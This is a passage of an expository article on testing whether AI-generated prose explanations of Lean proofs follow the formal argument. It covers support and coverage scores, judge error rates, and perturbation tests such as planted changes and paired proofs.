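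Hattrori and colleagues also translated several Lean proofs that nobody had written to match a textbook, though they didn't score the results. One is Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The translation follows the Lean proof well, but that proof is Euclid's argument with n! + 1, which a model would probably write anyway.

A more revealing example is the theorem that the interior of the closed ball (the points at distance at most r from a centre x) is the open ball (the points at distance less than r). Suppose that an interior point y were at distance exactly r. The Lean proof uses the line through x and y, whose points are x + c(y − x), with c = 1 giving y. A point on this line is in the closed ball only if c is between −1 and 1. Since y is interior to the ball, 1 would have to be interior to the interval from −1 to 1, but it is an endpoint.

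The generated prose keeps the line and the interval, so it evidently follows the Lean proof. But it then states that 1 is an interior point of the interval and goes on to the conclusion without saying that this is impossible. In the Lean file, a single `simp` derives that contradiction. The prose also wrongly states the theorem for every metric space, meaning any set with a notion of distance. In a space of two points at distance 1, the closed ball of radius 1 around either point contains both points, and so does its interior, but the open ball contains only the centre. The Lean theorem needs a space in which one can add and stretch vectors, an assumption that Mathlib makes earlier in the file. Although the explanation doesn't substitute a familiar proof for the formal one, it still gives the reader a false theorem and an argument without its final step.

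### Linking the prose to the Lean code

Another approach keeps the formal proof attached to the prose so that readers can consult it as they read. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) start with a written proof and have a coding agent produce a matching Lean version. The agent must establish claims in the same order as the prose, state them in `have` lines, and label each block with the sentence it belongs to. A second model links the two texts. Readers can then choose a number, see each sentence of the proof worked out for that number with values computed in Lean, and click on a claim to see the earlier steps it depends on.

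Sixteen computer science undergraduates each used both this interface and a plain written proof with the Gemini chatbot, on different theorems, with 15 minutes for each task. Afterwards they described the proofs from memory and answered questions about them. An instructor who didn't know which tool a student had used compared the descriptions in pairs, and preferred those written after the explorable version in 77.5% of comparisons on the first task and 90% on the second. On the remaining questions, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the explorable version and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better at putting scrambled proof steps in order after using the explorable version.

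The improvement may have come more from convenience than from Lean. On average, students looked at 10.8 numerical examples with the interface but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that the examples were quick to produce because of the Lean code.

The study has two limits as a guide to explaining a machine's proof. The prose came first and the Lean second, whereas an explainer has to start with the formal proof and then write the prose. The students also read only proofs on which the researchers found that the procedure worked well, so the results don't show whether a reader would notice a mismatch between the prose and the formal proof.

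Mismatches did occur elsewhere. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd, the written proof factors n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), but the agent's Lean proof substitutes n = 2k + 1. For n = 5, the prose gives 6 · 4 and the Lean proof gives k = 2. Links between the two texts can fail in such cases, which could alert a writer that the prose gives a different argument. A wrong link that looks right is more dangerous. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider incorrect worked examples probably the worst kind of error in their system, because the formal backing may lead readers to trust them.

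Tran Minh and colleagues describe a tool by Patrick Massot that converts a Lean proof into a web page of ordinary prose, where the reader can expand or collapse the argument at any level. This eases the conflict between faithfulness and readability, since the reader can hide the tedious steps and reopen them when needed.

### Precautions while writing

**Hiding the theorem's name** removes one cue that might lead the model to recall a textbook proof. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hattrori and colleagues tested this. The statement usually identifies the theorem anyway, and the model needs the statement to explain the proof. A writer could withhold the statement until the model has translated the intermediate claims. With Furstenberg's proof, the model would then describe open sets of integers before the writer revealed that the theorem was about primes. Readers lose nothing, because the writer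 can restore the name afterwards.

**Renaming the lemmas** works in the same way and is also untested in these experiments, but it has a clearer drawback. Gao and colleagues give the example of a Mathlib theorem about a group of matrices called `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma`. The model behind Open Bootstrapped Theorems was given only the short name `Gamma` and made up a different object to fit it. Herald's model was given the full name and got it right. Neutral labels such as `lemma_17` would make such inventions more likely unless each label came with the full statement or definition. Hattrori and colleagues keep Lean's names out of the finished prose, but their model still receives them, so this improves the style without removing the cue.

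**Translating subproofs in isolation** has the most evidence, since the recursive summaries come close to doing this. A model that sees only the steps for one claim has less to condense and fewer hints about the theorem. This helps less with a lemma that has its own textbook proof, like the bound on Bernoulli denominators. It also makes the explanation more repetitive and adds trivial detail. Hattrori and colleagues observed more trivial detail with simple proofs, which go through fewer rounds of condensing. The explanation also needs a passage on how the pieces fit together, and the model can substitute a familiar outline there.

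Citing a formal step for every sentence of an explanation makes it harder to add an argument that the Lean file doesn't contain. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses a strict form of this rule to generate training data. Its prompt requires a model to write a Lean proof in small steps and to explain each step without describing a stronger or more detailed argument than the Lean line proves. The prompt also forbids covering several claims with one opaque automation call. Anyone who also controls the solver could prompt it for proofs in this style, which would leave much less of the explanation to guesswork.

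The evaluation of 1,242 steps, where each sentence belonged to one tactic, comes closest to testing this rule, but it measured the accuracy of the sentences, not whether the rule prevents a model from substituting a different proof. A sentence can also cite a step that it doesn't describe. The comments about Lipschitz continuity stood directly above the Lean code and had nothing to do with it, so somebody still has to compare each sentence with the step it cites.

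Prose with a reference after every rewrite is barely readable. Citing the `have` lines and main lemmas is usually enough, with the references in the margin or behind a link. A useful remark with no step to cite, like the one about triangular numbers in the 1984 contest problem, can stay if the writer labels it as an addition.

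## Checking the explanation against the formal proof step by step

Comparing each sentence of the explanation with the step it cites can expose a claim that isn't in the formal proof, but it can't expose a proof step that the explanation leaves out. A full check therefore goes both ways, from the prose to the Lean file and back, and produces a score for each direction.

### The procedure and its two scores

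The checker starts from a record of the formal proof's intermediate claims, the goals before and after each tactic, the steps traced from the automation, and the library results the proof uses.

1. **List the main steps of the formal proof.** It is best to do this before reading the explanation, which might otherwise influence the choice.
2. **Split the explanation into single claims.** "Since a and b are even, a + b is even" makes one claim and uses two assumptions.
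3. **Match each claim to a formal step that establishes it, or mark it as unmatched.** The two must concern the same objects, and a fact that one text proves must not be an assumption in the other.
4. **Check the order.** If one claim relies on another, the matching formal steps should depend on each other in the same way. Independent steps can come in any order.
5. **Check the cited results.** A theorem that the prose invokes should be among the results that the formal proof uses at that point.
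6. **Compute the scores.**

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims that match a formal step}}{\text{all claims in the explanation}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{main formal steps that the explanation reports}}{\text{all main formal steps}}$$

Both counts should leave out the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, because every proof of the theorem shares them.

Using Lean to check whether each claim is true can't replace matching the explanation to the formal proof. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in their system, which uses Lean to find the first error in a written proof. If the written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c tests neither step. A substituted proof would pass a check for truth alone, since Lean could verify every claim in it.

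### Euclid's Proposition I.6

Proposition 6 in Book I of Euclid's *Elements* states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) print a very short Lean proof that bypasses Euclid's argument. An axiom of superposition lets one place a copy of a triangle elsewhere in the plane, and the proof uses it to lay a mirror image of ABC on ABC itself. An automation tactic for geometry, `euclid_finish`, then completes the proof.

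The source text doesn't show how `euclid_finish` gets to the conclusion. One way to fill in the argument gives three main steps:

- **F1.** Keep A in place and turn the triangle over. B lands at a point B′ on the ray from A through C, and C lands at a point C′ on the ray from A through B.
- **F2.** The copy has the same sides and angles as the original, so AB′ = AB, AC′ = AC, and the angle at B′ equals the angle at C.
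- **F3.** B′ is the point C. Otherwise the lines B′C′ and CB would be parallel, because they meet AC at equal angles. But they would also cross, because one of B′ and C′ would lie inside its side of the triangle and the other beyond it.

It follows that AB = AB′ = AC.

Now suppose an explainer gives Euclid's own proof as an account of this file. Mao and colleagues split that proof into 11 numbered pieces, which run roughly as follows:

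> If AB and AC are unequal, one is greater (1). Let it be AB (2). Cut off from AB a segment DB equal to AC, by Proposition I.3 (3), and join DC (4). Then DB = AC, and BC is common to the triangles DBC and ACB (5). The angle DBC equals the angle ACB (6). So DC = AB (7), and the two triangles are equal, by Proposition I.4 (8). This is absurd, since one is part of the other (9). So AB is not unequal to AC (10), and they are equal (11).

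Claims 10 and 11 state the conclusion, which leaves nine to check. None of them matches F1, F2 or F3. The formal proof has no point D and doesn't assume that the sides are unequal. Claim 6 comes closest, but it only restates the hypothesis, because D lies on AB. A lenient checker who counted it would get a support of 1/9 instead of 0/9.

The citations also differ. The Lean text cites superposition but not I.3 or I.4. A dependency distance would be less decisive here, because Euclid proves I.4 itself by superposition.

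Compare a short but faithful explanation:

> Turn the triangle over and lay it on itself with A in place. Because the angles at B and C are equal, B lands on C. So AB = AC.

The explanation makes two claims besides the conclusion. Both match formal steps, but it leaves out F2. The table also includes another explanation, which gives all three formal steps and then Euclid's proof, without saying that that proof isn't in the file.

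| Explanation | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid's proof by contradiction | 0/9 | 0/3 |
| The short faithful summary | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| The three formal steps, then Euclid's proof | 3/12 | 3/3 |

These counts are illustrative, and another checker might split either proof differently. In other proofs too, a substituted proof should score low on both support and coverage, while a faithful summary should have high support and lower coverage. High coverage with low support means the explainer has added material.

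A total score can hide a substitution that affects only one lemma. For example, if an explanation makes five claims about each of a formal proof's 20 main lemmas, but its claims about one lemma describe a textbook proof instead, the formal proof still supports 95 of the 100 claims. Long proofs therefore need a separate score for each lemma. When the formal proof is itself the familiar one, an explainer that ignored the file can score perfectly, and only tests that change the input can reveal that it did.

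### Five conditions from the reverse problem

Mao and colleagues work on the reverse problem. Their system, Pistis, takes a prose proof and writes a Lean proof that follows it. They require a faithful Lean proof to compile and to meet five other conditions. Scripts check three of these conditions, and human experts check the other two.

| Condition | What Pistis requires | Checked by | Use for an explanation |
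|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces of prose, joined in order, give back the whole text | Script | Unchanged, so that no sentence escapes the check |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes a single assertion | Expert | Unchanged |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each assertion and assumption keeps its meaning | Expert | The same comparison, starting from the Lean |
| Order | The assertions occur in the Lean proof in the order of the prose | Script | Only where one step depends on another |
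| Citation | Each proposition that the prose cites occurs in the Lean proof before the step that needs it | Script | Unchanged |

"Coverage" in the table means that the prose is split completely, which is different from the coverage score defined above. None of the five conditions can replace that score, because they all start from the prose and can hold however many further steps the Lean proof contains. An explanation of Proposition I.6 that consisted only of the sentence "AB = AC" would satisfy all five.

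The citation check has already caught a mistake in a published text. In the English edition of the *Elements* that Mao and colleagues used, the proof of Proposition III.1 cites Proposition I.9 for cutting a line in half, but I.9 is about halving angles. The correct reference is I.10. A reader who knows the argument could easily miss the wrong number.

Mao and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, because they constrain a proof's structure and can miss what its author intended. They also consider complete faithfulness impossible when translating prose into Lean, since Lean requires steps that a prose proof leaves out. A model explaining a formal proof in prose has more freedom, because prose can omit a step and still be valid.

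The researchers asked 14 formal-methods researchers and students to compare Pistis's proofs with those of LeanEuclid, an earlier Lean version of Book I. Reviewers saw the textbook proof and two Lean proofs in random order, with nothing to show which system wrote each. The researchers had also removed the labels that link Pistis's Lean steps to Euclid's sentences. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how closely a proof follows the textbook proof, Pistis averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. When asked which proof represented the textbook better, reviewers chose Pistis in 73.2% of comparisons.

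LeanEuclid's proofs are a mild test of the conditions because they mostly follow Euclid's argument in compressed form. Its proof of I.6, for example, works through both cases, AB greater and AC greater, where Euclid treats only one. It also uses `euclid_finish` to cover several of his sentences. The reviewers' scores show that experts notice differences of this size, but not how reliably the conditions would expose a substituted proof.

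### Low scores that come from granularity

A low score can also come from the choice of what counts as a formal step. Mehta, Lu and colleagues, in *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, measured this with LeanTutor, a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Their two measures correspond closely to the two scores here, with the student's proof in the place of the explanation:

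$$\text{information preservation} = \frac{\text{matched student steps}}{\text{all student steps}}, \qquad \text{non-dilution} = \frac{\text{matched Lean steps}}{\text{all Lean steps}}$$

Information preservation corresponds to support. Non-dilution corresponds to coverage, except that it counts every Lean step, not just the main ones. To match steps, the system translates each Lean step into prose, and a language model judges whether it makes the same claim as one of the student's steps.

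They applied the measures to 100 proofs from a linear algebra course at UC Berkeley, ten solutions to each of ten problems. They counted Lean steps in three ways.

| What counts as a Lean step | Information preservation | Non-dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| Sub-claims (`have` lines) | 0.763 | 0.405 |
| Tactic states | 0.410 | 0.104 |

Non-dilution falls from 0.793 to 0.104 between the first row and the last, although the students' proofs are the same. Most tactic states record a small rearrangement that no student would write down, so an explanation scored against every tactic state would appear not to follow the file. Information preservation also drops at that level, perhaps because a student's claim often corresponds to several tactic states together rather than to any single one.

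A coverage score means little unless the checker specifies what counted as a step. Lemmas and the more important `have` lines are the natural choice, as they are for citations. It also helps to score a second explanation of the same file that an expert has written or approved. If the second explanation also scores 0.4, then a score of 0.4 for the model's explanation isn't evidence that the model substituted a different proof.

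Units can also be too large. Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve, which divides a proof into small units, on 350 olympiad-style problems with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. It identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.43% of cases. This fell to 60.86% when they removed the small units and left only the original numbered steps. GPT-5.4 alone, reading the whole proof once, was correct in 72.29% of cases.

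Splitting a proof into smaller units can also alter it. Experts examined 50 of FaithSieve's decompositions and found that 43 preserved the original proof's first error. Splitting an explanation carries the same risk, because a model that rewrites a vague sentence as a precise claim may make the explanation match the Lean file more closely than the original wording did.

### Labels that show what went wrong

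Two explanations with a support of 0.6 can have quite different faults. FaithSieve sorts the steps of a proof by what they do. A step may derive a new fact, rewrite an expression, reduce the goal to an easier one, divide the problem into cases, or supply an object with a required property. These types help with matching. The Lean proof about even numbers supplies such an object, r + s, but the proof by remainders doesn't, so a reader can tell the two apart without comparing formulas.

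FaithSieve also scores whether a Lean statement m̂ expresses a prose claim m:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}}\; S_{\text{hol}}$$

The three parts are scores between 0 and 1 for the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning. Because the formula multiplies them, a statement with the right premises and an entirely wrong conclusion gets 0, whereas an average would give it partial credit. Wang and colleagues also reject any statement with the implication reversed, even if it scores well otherwise.

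Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, propose a more detailed method, which they call align-then-label. A checker draws links between phrases in the prose and pieces of the Lean text, then labels each link as faithful or unfaithful. A link may have nothing at one end. When the material supplied can't settle the matter, the label is "undecidable". Feng and colleagues apply the method to theorem statements and definitions, but it adapts readily to proofs:

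- **A claim linked to a step** is faithful if both express the same thing, and unfaithful if the explainer has changed it, for instance by weakening a bound.
- **A claim linked to nothing** is acceptable as commentary, such as a remark about the history of the theorem. It is a fault if the explanation presents it as part of the argument, as with the point D in Euclid's proof.
- **A step linked to nothing** is acceptable if it is routine, and a fault if the argument depends on it.
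- **An undecidable link** is the right label when a claim describes what an automation tactic did and nobody has traced the tactic.

Current models do this poorly. Feng and colleagues tested eight on 460 pairs of prose and Lean, and GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding faults. When they derived a single verdict for each pair from the links the model drew between the prose and the Lean, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs) was 93.1%. But it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in 4.5% of those with two or more faults. Most of the faults that models missed were in places where they had drawn no link. Running the models three times didn't solve the problem, since on average they missed nearly two thirds of the faults in all three runs.

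If the same holds for proofs, a model might recognise that an explanation departs from the file but miss most of the places where it does. Recognising this would be enough to reject the explanation but not to repair it. In about a third of the missed links, a model had drawn one broad link where there were several separate ones. This means a checker needs to give the model a list of claims and steps in advance instead of letting it choose its own.

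Models also tend to give a verdict even when they lack the context to decide. When Feng and colleagues withheld context that a judgment depended on, GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of the undecidable pairs as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest. A model judge could similarly assume that `euclid_finish` takes the textbook route.

### How often model judges are wrong

A language model that matches claims to steps was probably trained on the same textbooks as the model that wrote the explanation. Given Euclid's proof of I.6 and the Lean file, it may accept all nine claims because they are correct and about the right theorem, even if the Lean proof takes different steps. No published study measures how often this happens. Most available error rates are for judges that look for wrong mathematics or compare theorem statements.

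*QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and model graders of university-level proofs. The model graders treated a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and would award generous partial credit even after identifying a fatal error. This is a concern because such grading would favour a substituted proof.

Strong judges also accept some proofs that are plainly wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, though all 48 contained critical errors. Showing it a correct solution didn't fix this, and neither did a majority vote over five judgments. *LemmaBench* (2026) had mathematicians review 44 research-level proofs that a model judge had accepted, and they confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on the model that wrote the proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026)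 stopped using several smaller models as judges of correctness because they were too inaccurate or favoured the proofs of certain models.

FaithSieve's statement checker performs the task closest to matching a claim with a step. Two experts reviewed 135 of its decisions. It had accepted 105 of the 115 Lean statements they considered faithful and 13 of the 20 they considered unfaithful. Some of those 13 were trivial propositions, while others added assumptions or weakened the claim.

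Error rates like these would distort a support score badly. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that one can correct a judge's scores if people have measured how often it errs in each direction. Let t be the share of true matches that the judge accepts and f the share of false matches that it accepts. If the judge reports a support of o, the corrected value is

$$s = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

For FaithSieve's checker, t is 105/115, or about 0.91, and f is 13/20, or 0.65. A judge with those rates would on average report a support of 0.65 for an explanation in which no claim matched the file, and only 0.91 for a perfect one. A reported 0.70 would correct to about 0.19. The example is probably too pessimistic, because the 20 unfaithful statements came from attempts at a faithful translation and so resembled their sources more than Euclid's claims resemble superposition. Twenty is also a small sample.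 But a reported support of 0.7 means little until someone has estimated f for that judge, preferably on known substitutions.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026), a Qwen model judged whether Lean statements were exact formal versions of entries in the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Manual review found that 14 of 16 exact-match verdicts first counted as mistakes were correct. So judges may be quite dependable when a claim and a step are nearly the same in meaning, and weaker when the wording differs.

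In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) used two automatic judges to check whether Lean statements had the intended meaning. The judges' results differed by 7 percentage points on a model's first attempts, and by 26 to 37 points on statements revised using Lean's error messages. Much of the gap came from rewrites that were needed for Lean to accept the statements, which one judge misclassified as changes of meaning. When two judges disagree about a match, a person should look at it, since averaging their verdicts would hide the problem.

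### What scripts and expert readers add

A script has no knowledge of Euclid's proof that could bias its checks. Once someone has split the explanation into pieces and recorded which formal steps they match, a script can confirm that the pieces make up the whole text, that every cited step exists, that each step comes after the steps it depends on, and that the formal proof uses every theorem the prose names. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that its mechanical checks accepted a smaller share of incorrect Lean statements than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 did as judges. That result, too, is about statements rather than proofs.

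A script can check only what the explainer has made explicit. If the explainer of I.6 left out the references to I.3 and I.4, the citation check would have nothing to examine. A script also can't determine whether "B lands on C" expresses step F3. A person, or a model whose errors people have measured, has to decide that.

The person checking the explanation does not always need to be able to read Lean. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied a successor to LeanTutor that translates each Lean statement back into prose and shows it beside the student's own sentence. The model translating back is given only the Lean code and Lean's error messages, so it can't copy the student's wording. Experts reviewed 1,155 steps and judged that 40 no longer expressed what the student had written. The translation into Lean was solely at fault in 36 of those, and the translation back into prose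 was at least partly at fault in the other four. This suggests that a checker can first put each formal step into plain words and then compare prose with prose, although statements from an undergraduate course are easier than research mathematics.

The students in the study had little or no experience with Lean, but they agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. However, they had written the proofs and knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. Someone reading an explanation of a machine's proof wouldn't know this and would have to rely on the translated steps alone.

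Experts are slow, and they don't always agree. Four annotators with graduate-level knowledge needed about eight person-months to link and label the 460 pairs of Feng and colleagues. When a second annotator revised each item, the final version kept 81.9% of the original links. For a long file, it makes sense to send an expert the unmatched claims, the main steps missing from the explanation, and a random sample of the matches that the judge model accepted, to estimate its false matches. The sample should include lemmas with well-known textbook proofs, where the judge is most likely to make the same mistake as the explainer.

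## Testing whether the explanation depends on the formal proof

When the formal proof is itself the familiar one, support and coverage can't show whether the explainer read the file. One way to test this is to change what the explainer receives and compare its explanations. If it is reciting a familiar proof, they will be much the same.

Five tests build on this idea. No published study appears to have run any of them on explanations of Lean proofs, so the expected results below are predictions. The measurements come from similar experiments on code, logic and legal rules, and translation from prose into Lean.

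| Test | Procedure | Second formal proof needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement-only baseline | Compare the explanation with proofs the model writes from the theorem alone | No |
| Paired-proof test | Give the explainer different formal proofs of one theorem | Yes, prepared in advance |
| Planted change | Alter one step of the file and look for the change in the explanation | No, only an edited copy |
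| Scope test | Look for a hypothesis that the explanation needs and the formal proof never uses | No |
| Round trip | Turn the explanation back into Lean and compare the lemmas | Yes, which a prover writes from the explanation |

### The statement-only baseline

Before showing the explainer the Lean file, an evaluator can give it only the theorem and ask for a proof in prose. The evaluator repeats this several times in new conversations, because a model may be able to produce more than one proof, and then scores these texts against the formal proof in the same way as the real explanation.

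Suppose the file contains Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Most of the baseline texts will probably give the proof that multiplies the primes and adds 1, and their support will be near 0. If the explanation of the file also gives that proof and never mentions open sets, the model could have written it without the file. If the explanation describes open sets of integers and none of the baseline texts do, the file very likely influenced the explanation.

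A support score of 0.8 is weak evidence that an explanation follows the file if the baseline texts score 0.75 against the same file. The explainer may have ignored the file, or the solver may have found the familiar proof, in which case even a faithful explanation would resemble the baseline. This test can't distinguish between these cases. A big difference from the baseline doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because the explainer may have switched to another textbook proof.

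Jobanputra and colleagues compared messages written with and without a proof's intermediate steps. This was a milder version of this test, since the model still saw the starting facts and rules.

### Forty theorems with two proofs each

The paired-proof test can show whether an explainer follows the file even when some of the files contain familiar proofs. One possible design uses 40 theorems:

1. For each theorem, prepare a familiar and an unfamiliar formal proof, similar in length and style. Remove comments and lemma names that give the argument away.
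2. Toss a coin to choose one of the two, and have the explainer explain only that one.
3. Show a judge the explanation and both formal proofs, in random order, and ask which proof the explainer received.
4. Count the correct answers separately for familiar and unfamiliar proofs.

If the explanations contain no information about which file the model saw, each answer is correct with probability 1/2. This is true even if the judge always answers "familiar", because the coin is fair. The chance of 26 or more correct answers is then

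$$P(X \ge 26) = \sum_{k=26}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \frac{1}{2^{40}} \approx 0.04.$$

So 26 correct answers would be fairly good evidence that the explanations depend on the files. With 25, the chance is already about 0.08.

But the total isn't enough. The table shows the expected results for four explainers if the coin picks each kind of proof 20 times and the judge makes no mistakes on clear explanations.

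| Explainer | Correct on familiar proofs | Correct on unfamiliar proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every file | 20/20 | 20/20 | 40/40 |
| Always gives the familiar proof | 20/20 | 0/20 | 20/40 |
| Writes too vaguely for the judge to tell | about 10/20 | about 10/20 | about 20/40 |
| Substitutes for 14 of the 20 unfamiliar proofs | 20/20 | 6/20 | 26/40 |

An explainer that always substitutes is right about every familiar proof and wrong about every unfamiliar one, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. The last row is a bigger problem, because its explainer reaches the threshold of 26 despite substituting in 70% of the cases where it could have.

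The unfamiliar proofs therefore need their own threshold. If there are 20, a judge who guesses will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A score of 0 is just as informative, since a guessing judge would get all 20 wrong only about once in a million attempts. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an explainer that substitutes a familiar proof 14% of the time would still get one about 5% of the time.

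Finding the proofs takes the most work. The 19 Lean proofs that Nikolaou collected are suitable, but they cover only three theorems. One could ask a prover for a proof that avoids the main lemma of the familiar one, then inspect both dependency closures to make sure the second proof doesn't depend on that lemma through a library result it cites.

The judge can also identify the right proof from incidental clues. For example, if the model is given Furstenberg's proof but explains Euclid's, a variable name copied from the Lean file could still reveal which proof it was given. Giving the judge a plain summary of each proof instead of the Lean text removes most of these clues. Letting the judge answer "neither" also helps, because the model may explain a third proof. In the calculation above, "neither" counts as a wrong answer.

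### A planted change to one step

A tester can change a single step of the formal proof and check whether the model's explanation reflects the change. This doesn't require a second proof. The edited proof should still be valid, because otherwise the model may treat the change as a typo and correct it.

In Euclid's proof, we can make such a change by replacing $\prod S + 1$ with $6\prod S + 1$ throughout, repairing any lines this breaks, and checking that Lean accepts the result. The argument still works, because a prime in $S$ divides $6\prod S$ and so can't also divide $6\prod S + 1$. Textbooks have no reason to include the 6, so an explanation of the changed proof that uses $\prod S + 1$ probably came from memory.

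Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, did this with Python programs. They changed a statement, a value or a condition, asked a model to explain the code in plain English, and compared the explanations by hand to see whether the change was recognisable. Across 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, the change was recognisable in 49.3% of GPT-4's explanations and 85.3% of those from the newer GPT-5.2.

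Sometimes the explanation was too general to include the altered detail, and sometimes it described the original program, which is closer to substituting a familiar proof for the formal one. For example, after they deleted the line that moves an index forward in a merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, GPT-4 still wrote that the index moves forward. Labels also caused errors. When a program printed shopping carts after the word "Wallet:", GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances. A lemma name in a Lean file could have the same effect.

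For a proof, these failures support different conclusions. An explanation that uses $\prod S + 1$ contradicts the edited file. An explanation that mentions only "a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any member of S" is true of both versions and may simply be brief. The best step to change is one that the explanation of the original file already reports, because omitting the changed step is then stronger evidence that the explanation doesn't depend on the formal proof.

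Reporting the change is limited evidence that the explanation depends on the formal proof. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 reported a change, its explanation included words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may notice departures from a standard pattern without working out what the code does. An explainer could similarly remark on the unexpected 6 and then recite Euclid's proof. A reported change shows only that the model read that line, so testing a long file requires several changes, planted one at a time.

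Length probably also matters. On a separate set of 12 programs, GPT-4 reported 76.5% of the changes in single functions but only 17.3% in multithreaded programs, where several parts run at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with GPT-5.2. Its 85.3% score came from programs that were mostly single functions, far shorter than a research-level Lean file.

### Planted changes from prose into Lean

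For proofs, the nearest counterpart is the study by Gui and colleagues, listed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, of models that translate prose into Lean. They used 744 problems from two collections, miniF2F and MATH-500, and changed them in two ways:

- **Global perturbations** reword the whole theorem and proof, either freely or as numbered steps, without changing the mathematics. The translation should be correct as often as before.
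- **Local perturbations** are the small edits to a number, a symbol or the justification of one step. There were 2,637 of them.

Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro and the four provers, which were small, the seven models included two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow.

Rewording the prose alone changed how often models translated it correctly. A translation counted as fully correct if it compiled and a judge model found that both its statement and its proof matched the prose. On miniF2F, Gemini's rate ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% depending on the wording, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's from 1.2% to 12.7%. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini on the original wording but lower on all four rewordings.

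Much of this variation is chance. When ProofBridge translated the same miniF2F text twice, only one of the two outputs was fully correct in 18.4% of cases. When it translated two different wordings of the same problem, this happened in 20.1% of cases. Anyone comparing explanations of two files should therefore first collect several explanations of the same file to see how much they differ by chance.

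The table shows how often each model kept a local edit on miniF2F, in per cent. It leaves out translations that showed neither the original nor the edited content.

| Model | Number changed in the theorem | Number changed in the proof | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9 | 7.3 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0 | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
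| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9 | 10.1 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 4.1 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 78.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 52.8 | 32.6 | 28.6 |

When one proof contained the altered instruction "Rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge wrote Lean that rewrote 4 as 2². The highest figure for deleted justifications, the smallest Kimina model's 42.6%, is misleading because that model often left the proof empty. Without those outputs, the figure falls to 12.9%. Gemini's 4.1% is based on only 73 of 241 edits, because in the others an automation tactic usually finished the proof without the original or altered number appearing.

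These rates don't apply to explainers, because explainers don't have to produce Lean that compiles. That requirement may also be the main reason Gemini's 4.1% is so far below GPT-5.2's 85.3% on code, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

The difference between changing the theorem and changing the proof is more likely to carry over to explanations of Lean proofs. All seven models kept a changed number more often when it was in the theorem, as one would expect if they work out the proof mostly from the theorem and follow the supplied proof only loosely. An explainer that works this way would also miss changes in the middle of a Lean file.

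The study's instructions allowed its judge to count a single call to `nlinarith` as the same step as a named principle in the prose, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. This is reasonable when grading a translation into Lean, but with the same instructions, a judge grading explanations could accept one that cites a textbook inequality the tactic never used.

### A hypothesis the formal proof never uses

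Shipman and Conway used a scope test to tell proofs apart, and the same test can show that an explanation has substituted a different proof. If the explanation needs a hypothesis that the formal proof doesn't use, the two arguments differ at that point.

The checker first lists the hypotheses that appear in the proof term. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that this term exists only after Lean has compiled the file. For each hypothesis that does not appear in the term, the checker then rereads the explanation without assuming that hypothesis and looks for a sentence that no longer holds.

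Nikolaou's small proof checker provides an example. His formal theorem is that no finite set S is exactly the set of primes, so the proof may assume three things:

- S is finite.
- Every member of S is prime.
- S contains every prime.

The normal form he prints for Euclid's proof never uses the second assumption. For instance, adding 1 to S changes neither the product nor the rest of the argument. Suppose an explainer describes this file by giving Furstenberg's proof, which relies on 1 and −1 being the only integers that no member of S divides. That is false if 1 belongs to S, because 1 divides every integer, so the explanation needs an assumption that the formal proof doesn't.

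In practice, the opposite substitution is more likely, where the file contains Furstenberg's proof and the explanation gives Euclid's. The scope test wouldn't detect this, because Euclid's argument needs fewer assumptions. The test works only when the familiar proof is less general than the formal one, as with the diagonalisation of a symmetric matrix.

False alarms are possible too. An explanation may mention a hypothesis that it doesn't need, or use a special case to shorten a step. A tactic such as `simp` may also use a hypothesis unnecessarily, which would make the formal proof look less general than its argument is.

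### The round trip

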